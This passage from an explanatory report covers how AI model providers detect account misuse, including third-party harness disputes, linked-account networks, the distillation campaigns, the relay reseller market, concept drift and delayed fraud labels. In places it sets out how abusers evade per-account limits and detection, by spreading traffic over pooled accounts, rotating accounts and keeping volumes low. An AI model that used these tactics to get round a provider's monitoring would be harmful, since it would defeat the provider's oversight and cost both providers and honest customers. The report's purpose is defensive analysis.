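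Shihipar's stated reason was that outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose. Users suspected that the real reason was money. One estimated that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 through the API, compared with $200 for the top subscription. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic later also cited limited capacity.

The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block "very customer hostile", and others objected to being tied to one company's software. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) complained that a subscriber who preferred OpenCode's interface could not use it with a Claude plan. Some defended Anthropic, including a developer who thought a polite error message was about the gentlest response possible.

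Other providers took different positions on this kind of automation. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's timeline of the dispute, Google restricted the accounts of some Gemini subscribers without warning in February because they had connected through an agent tool called OpenClaw. At about the same time, OpenAI partnered with OpenCode and two other tools so that people could use those tools with their Codex subscriptions.

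Anthropic changed its position several times. In February, it published terms that limited subscription sign-in to Claude Code and the Claude website. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reports that from 5 April, subscribers had to buy extra usage or use an API key to run these third-party tools. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who admitted to being a demanding user found that the new arrangement cost $25 to $50 a day.

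In May, Anthropic announced that it would support outside tools again, with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that this announcement also drew angry replies. It explains that a fixed price is hard to sustain because a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

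Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* stated that third-party applications would continue to draw on subscription limits for the time being. But Invidious Musings reported in July that use of Pi, an outside harness, was still billed separately, by the token. The two accounts may concern different kinds of tools, since Anthropic's notice was about its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and Pi is a separate harness. Subscribers could easily have been confused about what they were allowed to do. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans, which gave those subscribers an approved way to run automated work with an API key.

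The usual signs of scripted access don't help much in this dispute. The account holder is the person paying, and code is what a provider expects from a programming tool. Anthropic also lets subscribers run its Agent SDK while signed in to their plans, so fast, regular requests with no one at the keyboard can be legitimate. Permitted and prohibited use differ mainly in which program sends the request, and OpenCode had disguised that. A provider that charges by the token has less need to detect these customers, because the choice of program matters much less to its costs.

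## Networks of linked accounts

A usage limit on each account doesn't stop one person from sending far more requests through many accounts. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day. Someone with 500 accounts can send 500,000 a day without breaking the limit. If the provider cuts the limit to 100, that person can still send 50,000, but many honest customers will run out of requests by midday.

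Usage profiles have the same weakness. An account that sends 60 requests a day on one subject could belong to a student or a small application, and if it has done so from the start, nothing about it is unusual. The provider will notice the 30,000 daily requests only if it looks at all 500 accounts together. Link analysis groups accounts that share something, such as a payment card, a network address, hours of activity or repeated text, so that the provider can judge each group as a whole.

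### Communities of interest

Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001), in *Communities of Interest*, applied this idea to AT&T's long-distance telephone network. They treated the network as a graph in which each phone number is a point and a line connects any two numbers that call each other. Each line is weighted by the number or length of the calls. The graph had hundreds of millions of points and as many new lines every day, which was too much to keep in full. So for each number, they kept only the nine numbers it called most and the nine that called it most, and grouped the rest as "other". They called the resulting small graph a community of interest.

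The system updated each community daily, much as Cahill and colleagues updated an account signature. If each number keeps 85% of its old weight and gains 15% of its weight for the new day, the community reflects roughly the past month. In an example from *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a number with no earlier calls and a weight of 10 today enters the community at 1.5, which is enough to push out the weakest of the nine numbers already there.

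Cortes and colleagues used these communities to look for fraud among new customers. One week after an account opened, they counted the known fraudulent numbers in its community, then ranked new accounts by that count. AT&T's security staff investigated 105 cases. Accounts with more fraudulent numbers in their communities were more likely to be fraudulent, with rates ranging from roughly 40% to 100% on the researchers' chart. This is a good result for a list of suspects, but it covers only cases already selected for investigation, so it does not show how much fraud the ranking missed or how often an ordinary customer has a few fraudulent contacts.

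The researchers also used communities to recognise people who came back. Someone AT&T had disconnected for fraud might open a new account under a stolen name but would probably still call the same friends. Checking each day's tens of thousands of new accounts against a library of 1,000 recent fraudulent ones took tens of millions of comparisons. The researchers gave more weight to shared contacts that few accounts called. Two strangers may well both call a widely advertised customer service line, but a private number that only two accounts ever call is much stronger evidence that one person is behind both.

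Becker and colleagues describe a case that resembles a developer misstating an application's purpose. Owners of adult chat lines registered toll-free numbers as flower shops or sweet shops, sometimes with stolen credit cards, and left the bills unpaid. AT&T had only false names to pursue, but it found the next chat line by following the callers who moved to it. Becker and colleagues, who worked for AT&T, call this method "quite successful" but give no detection rate.

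### Links between model accounts

Model accounts do not call one another, so a provider has to connect them through things they share.

| What the accounts share | Why it might suggest one operator | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person pays for all of them | An employer or university pays |
| Network address | One machine sends all the requests | An office, campus or cloud data centre |
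| Timing | The accounts start and stop together, or take turns | A school timetable or a working day |
| Repeated text | One program fills in the same template | A popular prompt, or the same homework |

As in the telephone research, a shared detail should count for less when many accounts share it. A payment card shared by six accounts links 15 pairs, while a university's network address shared by 5,000 accounts links about 12.5 million, nearly all of them pairs of people who have never met. If a provider gave both kinds of link the same weight, it would mostly find unrelated university users.

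Once the provider has a plausible group of accounts, it can combine their traffic and use tests that work badly on small amounts. Liu and colleagues' detector, for example, worked far better on batches of 1,500 requests than on batches of 100. If 15 linked accounts send 100 requests each, the provider can test all 1,500 at once. Combining traffic only helps if the accounts belong together and the provider has a suitable record of honest traffic to compare them with.

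### SIM boxes and relays

SIM-box fraud is the closest telephone parallel to a pool of AI model accounts. A SIM box holds many SIM cards, often prepaid. It receives international calls over the internet and passes them into the mobile network as local calls, so the operator loses the higher international charge. Because the box spreads the calls over many cards, no single card needs to show unusually heavy use.

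The cards may still behave oddly. According to *Bypass Fraud Detection* (2017), most SIM boxes use only voice services, and the traditional ones call large numbers of different people. Some fraudsters have responded by giving each card its own list of people to call, so that its contacts look ordinary. A limit on the number of contacts per card then fails for much the same reason as a limit on requests per account.

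Other detectors look for traces of the call's detour through the internet. *Bypass Fraud Detection* describes a system that checks the audio for distortions, classifies individual calls, and then builds a profile of each SIM card. *SigN* (2025) looks for unusual delays instead.

A relay is a service that forwards customers' requests to a provider through accounts the relay controls. Forwarding leaves the text unchanged, so a provider cannot detect a relay by looking for distortion, but it may be able to detect one when the relay switches accounts. If the relay moves a customer to another account partway through a conversation, the first request on that account will include the earlier turns, with answers that the model gave to a different account. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who described the relay market for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, notes that relays that rotate accounts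 often lose the savings from cached text, which suggests that such moves happen. A shared conversation would be a much stronger link between accounts than a shared address, although an honest developer who spreads traffic over two accounts could also produce one.

### Three distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest public case of linked model accounts. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objected because these companies were competitors using its model against its terms, and because it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

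| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

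Patterns across prompts and accounts revealed the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability, are hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading requests across them. Some prompts from these accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which would be useful for training another model to reason.

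Signals like these can show that accounts work together, and perhaps for what purpose, but not who runs them. Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same actors to name the companies. It could have named the wrong company even if it was right that the accounts were coordinated. A provider can reasonably suspend accounts on good evidence of coordination alone, but a public accusation also requires good evidence of who runs them.

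Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it has not published the metadata or said how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent. It also competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic observed that nearly half of the traffic in MiniMax's campaign moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This would be weak evidence on its own, because honest developers also like to try new models.

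The US government later made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September, names these three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It adds some support to Anthropic's account but may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had already said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. Its dates may also be unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

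The three agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and other intermediaries. This makes sense because Anthropic found that the account networks used both its own API and cloud platforms. A cloud platform may be the only party that sees the payment card, so neither it nor Anthropic can find all the links alone.

### What 670 exchanges per account hides

The 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted 30 days, the average account had about 22 exchanges a day, fewer than many honest programmers have in a morning. If they lasted six months, it had about four a day. A daily limit low enough to stop the average account would make the product nearly useless.

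But there may have been no typical account. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even with 999 accounts, it would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges per account, or five times the overall average. Use within a campaign could be even more uneven. If 1% of the 24,000 accounts had sent half of the 16 million exchanges, those 240 accounts would have averaged about 33,000 each, and the rest about 340. A limit on each account might then have stopped half of the traffic without affecting the other 99% of accounts.

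The average also doesn't reflect that an account may carry traffic from several people, some of whom have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic says that one proxy network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, but it does not say how many of those accounts are among the 24,000.

This is the basis of Qian's criticism. She argues that Anthropic, and a White House memo of April 2026 that made similar claims, misread the proxy economy as something a few Chinese laboratories had designed to extract American models. She describes a much larger market, open to anyone, whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Qian relies partly on informal conversations, and her article does not rule out that the three companies distilled Claude. Anthropic itself says that the laboratories bought access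 from commercial resellers. Her point matters most for how a provider interprets a group of linked accounts, because the links may correctly identify a relay's accounts when the laboratory is only one of the relay's many customers.

### How the relay market works

Relays operate quite openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like them advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

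Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, divides the market into four layers:

1. Merchants sell payment cards and accounts registered in bulk.
2. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind one API.
3. Relays turn that API into a product with billing and customer support.
4. Developers, companies and some distillers buy the access.

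Some operators run both a pool and a relay, so the layers overlap. Lenhard, writing on a vendor's blog, drew partly on a Chinese forum where operators discuss their business. The forum's claims about people making millions from distillation deserve little weight, but Qian describes much the same structure as Lenhard and adds that most participants run only one or two of its parts. When a provider bans a pool's accounts, the merchants can sell the operator new ones.

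Relays charge far less than the official price. Qian reports that a relay usually charges one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, about 14% of the official price at seven yuan to the dollar. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays that Lenhard tracks have median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The buyer would get about $55 of usage for each dollar spent. Lenhard gives this figure as 13 cents, but 0.13 is the price in yuan of one dollar's credit.

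Some of the discount comes from cheap or free accounts. Operators collect trial credits, resell other customers' unused allowances, exploit educational discounts, and divide one $200 subscription among several people. Others use stolen cards or reverse their payments after using the service. Qian could not establish how large the stolen share is. Lenhard adds that pools take access from applications built on models, including support chatbots that lack strict controls. A relay could therefore draw on the furniture shop's chat window, and the provider would find nothing wrong with the shop's payment details.

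Relays can also save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one they sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models through undisclosed routes and get around regional restrictions. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested three popular ones through 24 endpoints, each offering a particular model. Eleven endpoints failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and three more gave answers well outside the expected range. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the three services. These tests are probabilistic and cannot prove which model was behind an endpoint, but they suggest that a relay's sales are a poor measure of misuse, because a provider never receives the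 requests that a relay sends to a cheaper model.

Relays may make money in a third way, by selling their customers' conversations as training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers describe this as the real business, but nobody has confirmed its scale.

### 10,867 relays or 80,000

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives two figures for the size of the market: more than 80,000 servers in the headline and over 10,800 in the summary. Both come from the security company Team Cymru, whose researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scans. Their total later passed 80,000. The increase may come from a longer search as much as from new relays.

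Neither figure is a count of proven misuse. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that researchers analysed a sample of 100 servers and found them relaying traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. Companies also run such servers for legitimate reasons, such as reducing the cost of repeated requests. The number of servers also doesn't show how many accounts or customers are involved, since a relay could serve thousands of people or only a few.

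The scans may also have missed much of the market. Of the 10,867 relays, 99% ran one of two related programs, sub2api and Claude Relay Service. Lenhard writes that almost every relay he has examined runs one-api or new-api, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found those two behind 11 of their 17 services. The three investigations probably covered different parts of the market, so 80,000 is probably not the total.

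Team Cymru could see traffic going directly to Anthropic's API from 17 relays. These relays sent about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated use, but the researchers could not read the prompts and did not claim to have confirmed distillation. Honest programmers could also produce a high ratio, because coding tools send long files and conversation histories and often get short answers back. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. A provider that grouped accounts only by hosting company would therefore miss most of the links between accounts.

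Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) studies the market through payments. Of the 100 services it surveyed, 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets that it suspects are linked to China rose in the days after new American models came out, though Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, says it cannot confirm why. These payments go to the relay, so a model provider would see only the cards that the relay uses to pay for its own accounts.

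Resold access has also become a concern for network defenders. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is good evidence that attackers use resellers, but the agency did not say how many do. An attacker who runs an open model needs no account with a provider, so even perfect link analysis would not stop all of these attacks.

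### Innocent clusters

Suppose a university buys 5,000 accounts for its students. The accounts share a payer and a network address, and they are all inactive during the holidays. Every Monday, 300 students ask about the same statistics exercise. The accounts match on all four kinds of link in the table, but all four follow from one institution buying the accounts, so they are not independent evidence. A system that added up the links would rank the university as more suspicious than many real account farms.

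The provider can avoid this mistake if it knows that the university is the customer. This is harder when students buy their own accounts, or when someone has falsely claimed to be a university. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for them. Honest members of those programmes therefore look more like known fraudsters than most customers do.

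A firm whose 200 employees share one network address is usually easier to clear of suspicion. If the accountants ask about tax and the programmers about code, the accounts have little in common beyond the address. A translation agency would be harder to clear, because its employees might all use the same instructions for the same kind of work. The provider would need to look at what the group is producing, and perhaps ask the agency about it.

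Pupils with the same exercise share text and timing, two of the signals Anthropic describes. If 300 pupils each send five questions, the provider sees 1,500 similar requests in an evening. Waiting a week would probably let the provider tell them from a distillation campaign, since the pupils will have moved on to another exercise. The operators of a campaign may also change its subject, but they have a reason to keep sending large numbers of carefully built prompts. If the accounts do belong to a campaign, waiting gives its operators another week to collect responses.

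A relay's customers are the hardest case, because the relay really is breaking the provider's rules. Suppose the developer of the recipe application buys cheap access from a relay, believing it is an ordinary discount service. The application's requests reach the provider spread over accounts that also carry other people's traffic, so the application has no usage profile of its own. If the provider suspends the whole pool, the application stops working, and its developer has no account with the provider through which to complain. Such customers may also be victims of the relay. In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security's *AI Transfer Stations* warned Chinese users that some relays leak or resell their data.

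Zhang, Jiang and colleagues do not treat the use of a shadow API as misconduct in itself, because high prices or regional restrictions may lead researchers to use one. AT&T took a similar view of the chat lines' callers, who Becker and colleagues note were not necessarily fraudulent, though their calls led to accounts that were. A link to known fraud raised an account's score, perhaps enough to put it on a list for investigation. An analyst then examined the calls and could contact the customer before blocking anything. A provider can investigate a relay's pool of accounts in the same way, but it can contact only the people who registered them, and they are unlikely to pass the message on.

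## Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in the data a detector receives, or in the relation between those data and what the detector has to predict. A detector that works well in March can therefore work badly in June, even if nobody changes it.

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift with two quantities: X, which is everything the detector can observe about a case, and y, which is the correct label. For model traffic, X could be the topic, length and timing of a request, and y whether the request is misuse. Drift has occurred if the joint probability p(X, y) differs between two dates. This can happen in three ways:

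- The mix of requests changes, or p(X). The furniture shop starts selling garden furniture, and customers ask about waterproof covers. These questions are as legitimate as the old ones.
- The share of misuse changes, or p(y). A popular video tells pupils that the shop's chat does homework, and homework rises from one request in 1,000 to one in 50.
- The same request comes to mean something different, or p(y|X). The recipe application launches a tool for building restaurant websites. A request for code was probably misuse on Monday, but on Tuesday it is what customers pay for.

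Gama and colleagues call a change in p(y|X) "real" concept drift, because it can make the detector's old decisions wrong. A change in the share of misuse can have this effect too. In the invented figures for the recipe application, code makes up 70% of misuse and 1% of honest requests. If 0.1% of all requests are misuse, a request for code has about a 7% chance of being misuse. If 1% are misuse, the chance is 41%, and if 5% are, it is 79%. A sensible provider would treat the same request for code differently at each of these three rates.

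### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is sudden when one pattern replaces another at once, as when a developer releases a new version to every customer overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while. For example, a developer might move a tenth of its customers to the new version in the first week and half in the second. Gama and colleagues also describe incremental drift, in which the pattern changes in many small steps. Customers might write slightly longer messages each month as they learn what a chatbot can do.

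In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns. A homework application is busy in term time and quiet in August, so its provider should compare this September with last September, not with August. This comparison only works for applications that have been running for at least a year.

A single odd event, such as one customer pasting a whole catalogue into the furniture shop's chat, is not drift and gives the provider no reason to change the shop's profile. It may take several days to tell an odd event from the start of a lasting change. A detector that learns only from the latest few days adapts quickly but is easily misled by noise, while one that learns from several months is steadier but slower to adapt.

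### When the amount of fraud changes

Fawcett and Provost simulated changes in the share of fraud to test DC-1, their detector for cloned phones. They trained one version on data in which 20% of account-days were fraudulent and kept it fixed. For a second version, they reset the alarm threshold for each new level of fraud, using training data with that level. They tested both on data in which 1% to 25% of account-days were fraudulent. The second version cost less throughout, and its advantage grew as the level of fraud moved further from 20%.

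A rough calculation shows why. In the main test, a fraudulent day cost the phone company about $18 if nobody detected it, and a false alarm cost $5. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest days. Among 5,000 account-days with 1% fraud, it would raise about 250 false alarms, costing roughly $1,240. The 50 fraudulent days would cost about $900 if none were detected, so the company would lose less money without the detector. At 20% fraud, the same detector would raise 200 false alarms, costing $1,000, and could prevent up to $18,000 in losses.

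The simulation covers only the simplest form of drift, in which the number of fraudsters changed and their habits stayed the same. The adjusted version also had the advantage of getting labelled examples from each new mix straight away. Fawcett and Provost write that the level of fraud changed dramatically from month to month, so a real company would have needed new labels roughly every month.

### A drift detector step by step

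The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is one of the oldest drift detectors. It adds up small departures from the normal level until they are too large to ignore:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ)

Here xₜ is how far today's figure is above normal, δ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and gₜ is the running total, which starts at zero. The test raises an alarm when gₜ exceeds a threshold, λ, and then resets gₜ to zero.

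Suppose the recipe application normally receives 50 requests for code a day, with a standard deviation of 7. The provider sets the allowance at 4 and the threshold at 28, or four standard deviations. The application then receives about ten extra requests a day from the third day on.

| Day | Requests for code | Above normal | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
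| 2 | 47 | −3 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 59 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 62 | 12 | 8 | 19 |
| 6 | 58 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| 7 | 61 | 11 | 7 | 30 |

The alarm comes on day 7. No single day was two standard deviations above normal, so a test of one day at a time would probably have missed the change. A lower threshold or a smaller allowance would detect it sooner but raise more false alarms. With these settings, a perfectly steady application would set off a false alarm roughly once every 18 months, so a provider testing 10,000 such applications would get about 18 a day.

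CUSUM requires the normal level in advance. ADWIN, another method in the survey, instead compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent data. It assumes no particular distribution, so it needs stronger evidence to signal a change. With a week of the recipe application's traffic in each part and the default settings, ADWIN would signal a change only if code rose from 1% of requests to about 2.4%. It would therefore miss the ten extra requests a day, which raise the share to 1.2%.

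### Change is not proof of misuse

The ten extra requests could come from someone who uses the recipe application as a free programming assistant. They could also come from cooks who want to put recipes on their websites, or from customers trying a feature that the developer launched on day 3. CUSUM would raise an alarm on the same day in each case, because its only input is the daily count.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) separates detecting drift from understanding when, how and where it occurs. A provider could work out that the change began on a Tuesday, affects only code, and comes mostly in the evening, and still not know whether the developer approves of it.

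Misuse can also go undetected. Suppose the developer withdraws a website tool and its 50 daily users leave, but a freeloader starts sending 50 requests for code a day. Every request is now misuse, but the count has not changed. Gama and colleagues point out that real drift can be invisible in the incoming data.

Other drift detectors monitor the classifier's mistakes instead of its inputs. One method in the survey records the lowest error rate so far, issues a warning when the current rate is about two standard deviations higher, and signals drift at three. This could expose the freeloader, but only if someone reports which of the classifier's decisions were wrong.

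Adapting automatically is also risky. When ADWIN detects a change, it discards the older data, which is sensible if the developer has launched a new feature. But if the change is misuse, the provider loses its record of legitimate traffic and the misuse becomes the baseline. Cahill and colleagues reduce this risk by updating signatures cautiously.

### How fast model use changes

Honest use of models has changed quickly. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) analysed about two quadrillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models. They classed tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to an outside tool, such as a database or a program that edits files.

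| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 8.5% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8% |

The share jumped in May 2025, but the jump lasted only a month. A provider that had reset its baseline for normal use in May would have had to reset it again in June. The share then barely moved during the summer, but rose every month after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September.

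These figures cover a whole platform, so they do not show how many existing accounts changed. New customers could account for much of the rise. Counting tokens also exaggerates the shift, because agents use more tokens per request. In a sample from June to October 2026, the average agent task used 48,282 tokens per request and the average coding task 61,007, compared with 9,477 for everything else. This difference also causes a problem for usage profiles, because an honest application that moved from ordinary requests to agent tasks could use five times as many tokens per request from one day to the next.

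New models also change traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that new open models on OpenRouter often reached production-scale use within weeks of release, and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. A provider that treats a switch to an unfamiliar model as suspicious would therefore flag many honest developers after every major release.

Some usage changes more slowly. The Decoder (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks on Anthropic's Claude website fell from 24% of traffic to 19% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a noticeable change for three months, but a profile of those tasks from November would still have been useful in February. These data cover a chat product, whose users may change their habits more slowly than software developers change their code.

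*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that the move to agents was smallest among individual users and larger among organisations. A provider therefore cannot correct every profile by the average change. If it did, a shop that still ran a simple chatbot would no longer match its profile, and long agent tasks that a misuser sent through its account might look normal.

### One honest upgrade

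Suppose the furniture shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can look up orders, contact couriers and rearrange deliveries. The next morning, the shop's requests have a new system prompt, offer the model six tools instead of one, and go to a newer model. Each customer question also leads to several requests. Someone who stole the shop's API key could cause all of these changes too.

To tell drift from theft, the provider can check whether the shop's requests still come from its usual servers and still mostly concern furniture. It can also compare the shop with similar applications. If hundreds of support chatbots change in the same way in the week after a model release, the release is a better explanation than hundreds of thefts. But misusers also switch to new models, as the MiniMax campaign showed.

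Even the system prompt and the list of tools can change without any decision by the account holder. Many programmers use ready-made coding agents, whose makers write the instructions sent to the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracks changes in these instructions across five such agents, which had 1,911 stable releases among them by 25 August 2026. Each release could have changed the instructions. A provider can allow for these changes if it recognises the agent and its version, since thousands of other accounts will receive the same update.

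The simplest solution would be for developers to announce major changes in advance. The provider could then expect usage to change on that date and build a new profile, though a dishonest developer could also announce a change to disguise misuse.

### Late and selective labels

A provider needs recent labels to find out whether drift has made a detector worse. Even the telephone companies' labels were rough. In Fawcett and Provost's data, the customer and the company settled on a range of dates for the fraud, and the company credited the calls in that range after removing obviously legitimate ones. If they disagreed about the dates, the company usually accepted the wider range, so some legitimate calls were labeled as fraud.

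Crediting also sometimes erased or replaced fields in a call's record, and the rule-learning program wrongly treated the altered values as excellent signs of fraud. Fawcett and Provost found five or six such values and removed the affected records. They also waited two weeks before retrieving the data so that more of the fraud would be discovered first.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) studied the delay more closely in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. In the system they describe, a classifier ranks each day's card payments by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. Each call provides labels for all the recent payments on that card. Any other payment remains unlabelled until the cardholder disputes it or enough time passes for the company to assume it is genuine. The company therefore has only a few recent labels, which come from suspicious cards, and many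 old labels for the other cards.

The researchers had more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. They trained two classifiers, one only on the investigators' labels from the previous 15 days and the other only on eight days of late labels. The system averaged the two classifiers' estimates of the chance that each payment was fraudulent. The table compares this method with the alternatives on the larger of their two datasets, from 2014 and 2015.

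| Training labels | Fraud among alerted payments | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and late labels, in separate classifiers | 77% | 37 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32 |
| Every label from the past week, with no delay | 63% | 30 |
| Investigators' and late labels, in one classifier | 61% | 25 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25 |

Mixing all the labels together wasted the investigators' work, because the late labels vastly outnumbered theirs. Surprisingly, the investigators' labels alone produced better alerts than a complete set of labels with no delay, which no real company could have. Learning from suspicious cases helped more in choosing which 100 cards to check than learning from the mass of ordinary ones. Of these classifiers, the one trained only on the investigators' labels was the worst at ranking all payments, so its advantage applied only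 to the top of the list.

Drift itself did less damage than one might expect, and fresh labels from investigators helped much more than daily retraining on late ones. In a test with labels 15 days late, a classifier trained once and never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100. One retrained every day on the late labels found 24, and the pair of classifiers, which used the fresh labels, found 38. On the smaller dataset, from 2013 and 2014, the figures were 20, 24 and 38.

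The researchers also created sudden drift by joining months that did not follow each other. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the pair of classifiers and by 12.5% with late labels alone. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) had earlier reported that alerts became much less precise in December and attributed the drop to Christmas shopping. The later study found that precision also depends heavily on how many cards are fraudulent on a given day, so shopping habits may not fully explain the drop.

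A serious weakness of the investigators' labels is that they cover only cards the classifier had already scored as suspicious. If a new kind of fraud gets a low score, no investigator phones the cardholder. The researchers tried a standard correction that gives less weight to cases the system was more likely to select. It made the results worse, reducing the share of fraud among alerted payments from 73% to 68% on the larger dataset. The cases most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the most useful examples.

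### Who could label model traffic?

The third premise of the argument for borrowing fraud methods is that feedback on alarms is timely. With payment cards, that feedback depends on cardholders disputing payments, but most misuse of models has no equivalent person to report it.

By default, card companies treat a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it for long enough, which is reasonable because many cardholders check their statements. The same rule would be particularly harmful here. When a pupil does homework in the furniture shop's chat, nobody will dispute the half cent it costs, so after a week the rule would label the homework as legitimate use. The provider would then retrain the detector on that label, making it even less likely to flag homework.

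Labels would have to come from different people for different kinds of misuse:

| Kind of misuse | Possible source of labels | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft | The developer, from its bill and its logs | Thefts too small for anyone to notice |
| Repurposing | The developer, by reading conversations | It takes time, and the cost may seem too small to bother |
| Misstatement | Victims, or investigators who try the application | Victims seldom know which model was involved |
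| Resale | Investigators who buy access from a relay | Each purchase exposes only the accounts that handle it |

The premise holds best for large key thefts, though even then the developer's complaint may come only with the next bill.

Test purchases could provide unusually good labels for resale. An investigator could buy access from a relay, send a sentence that nobody else would write, and find the account that passed it to the provider. That account certainly carries resold traffic, but its owner may be innocent, because the relay might be using a stolen key.

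A provider could also have its own investigators read the requests that a detector flags. As in the card system, their labels would arrive quickly and be biased towards what the detector already recognises. They would be less certain than card labels, because a card investigator can ask the cardholder whether they made a purchase. Someone who reads a request for Python code in a furniture shop's traffic can see that it is off topic, but would have to ask the shop whether it objects.

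The provider would have to check some accounts at random to learn what the detector misses. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rule this out for card companies, because every random check takes time that an investigator could spend on a riskier card. For a model provider, random checks would also find cases slowly. If one account in 1,000 is misused and investigators check 100 random accounts a day, they will find about 36 cases in a year. That is enough to estimate the share of accounts that are misused to within about a third, but far too few to train a detector for several kinds of misuse. Many of the cases would also be out of date by the end of the year.

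## How misusers adapt to detection

Suppose a provider starts flagging any recipe application that receives 50 more requests for code than usual in a day. A freeloader who has been sending 60 a day finds out and cuts back to 40. The drop is a response to the detector, even though it looks like fading interest in free code.

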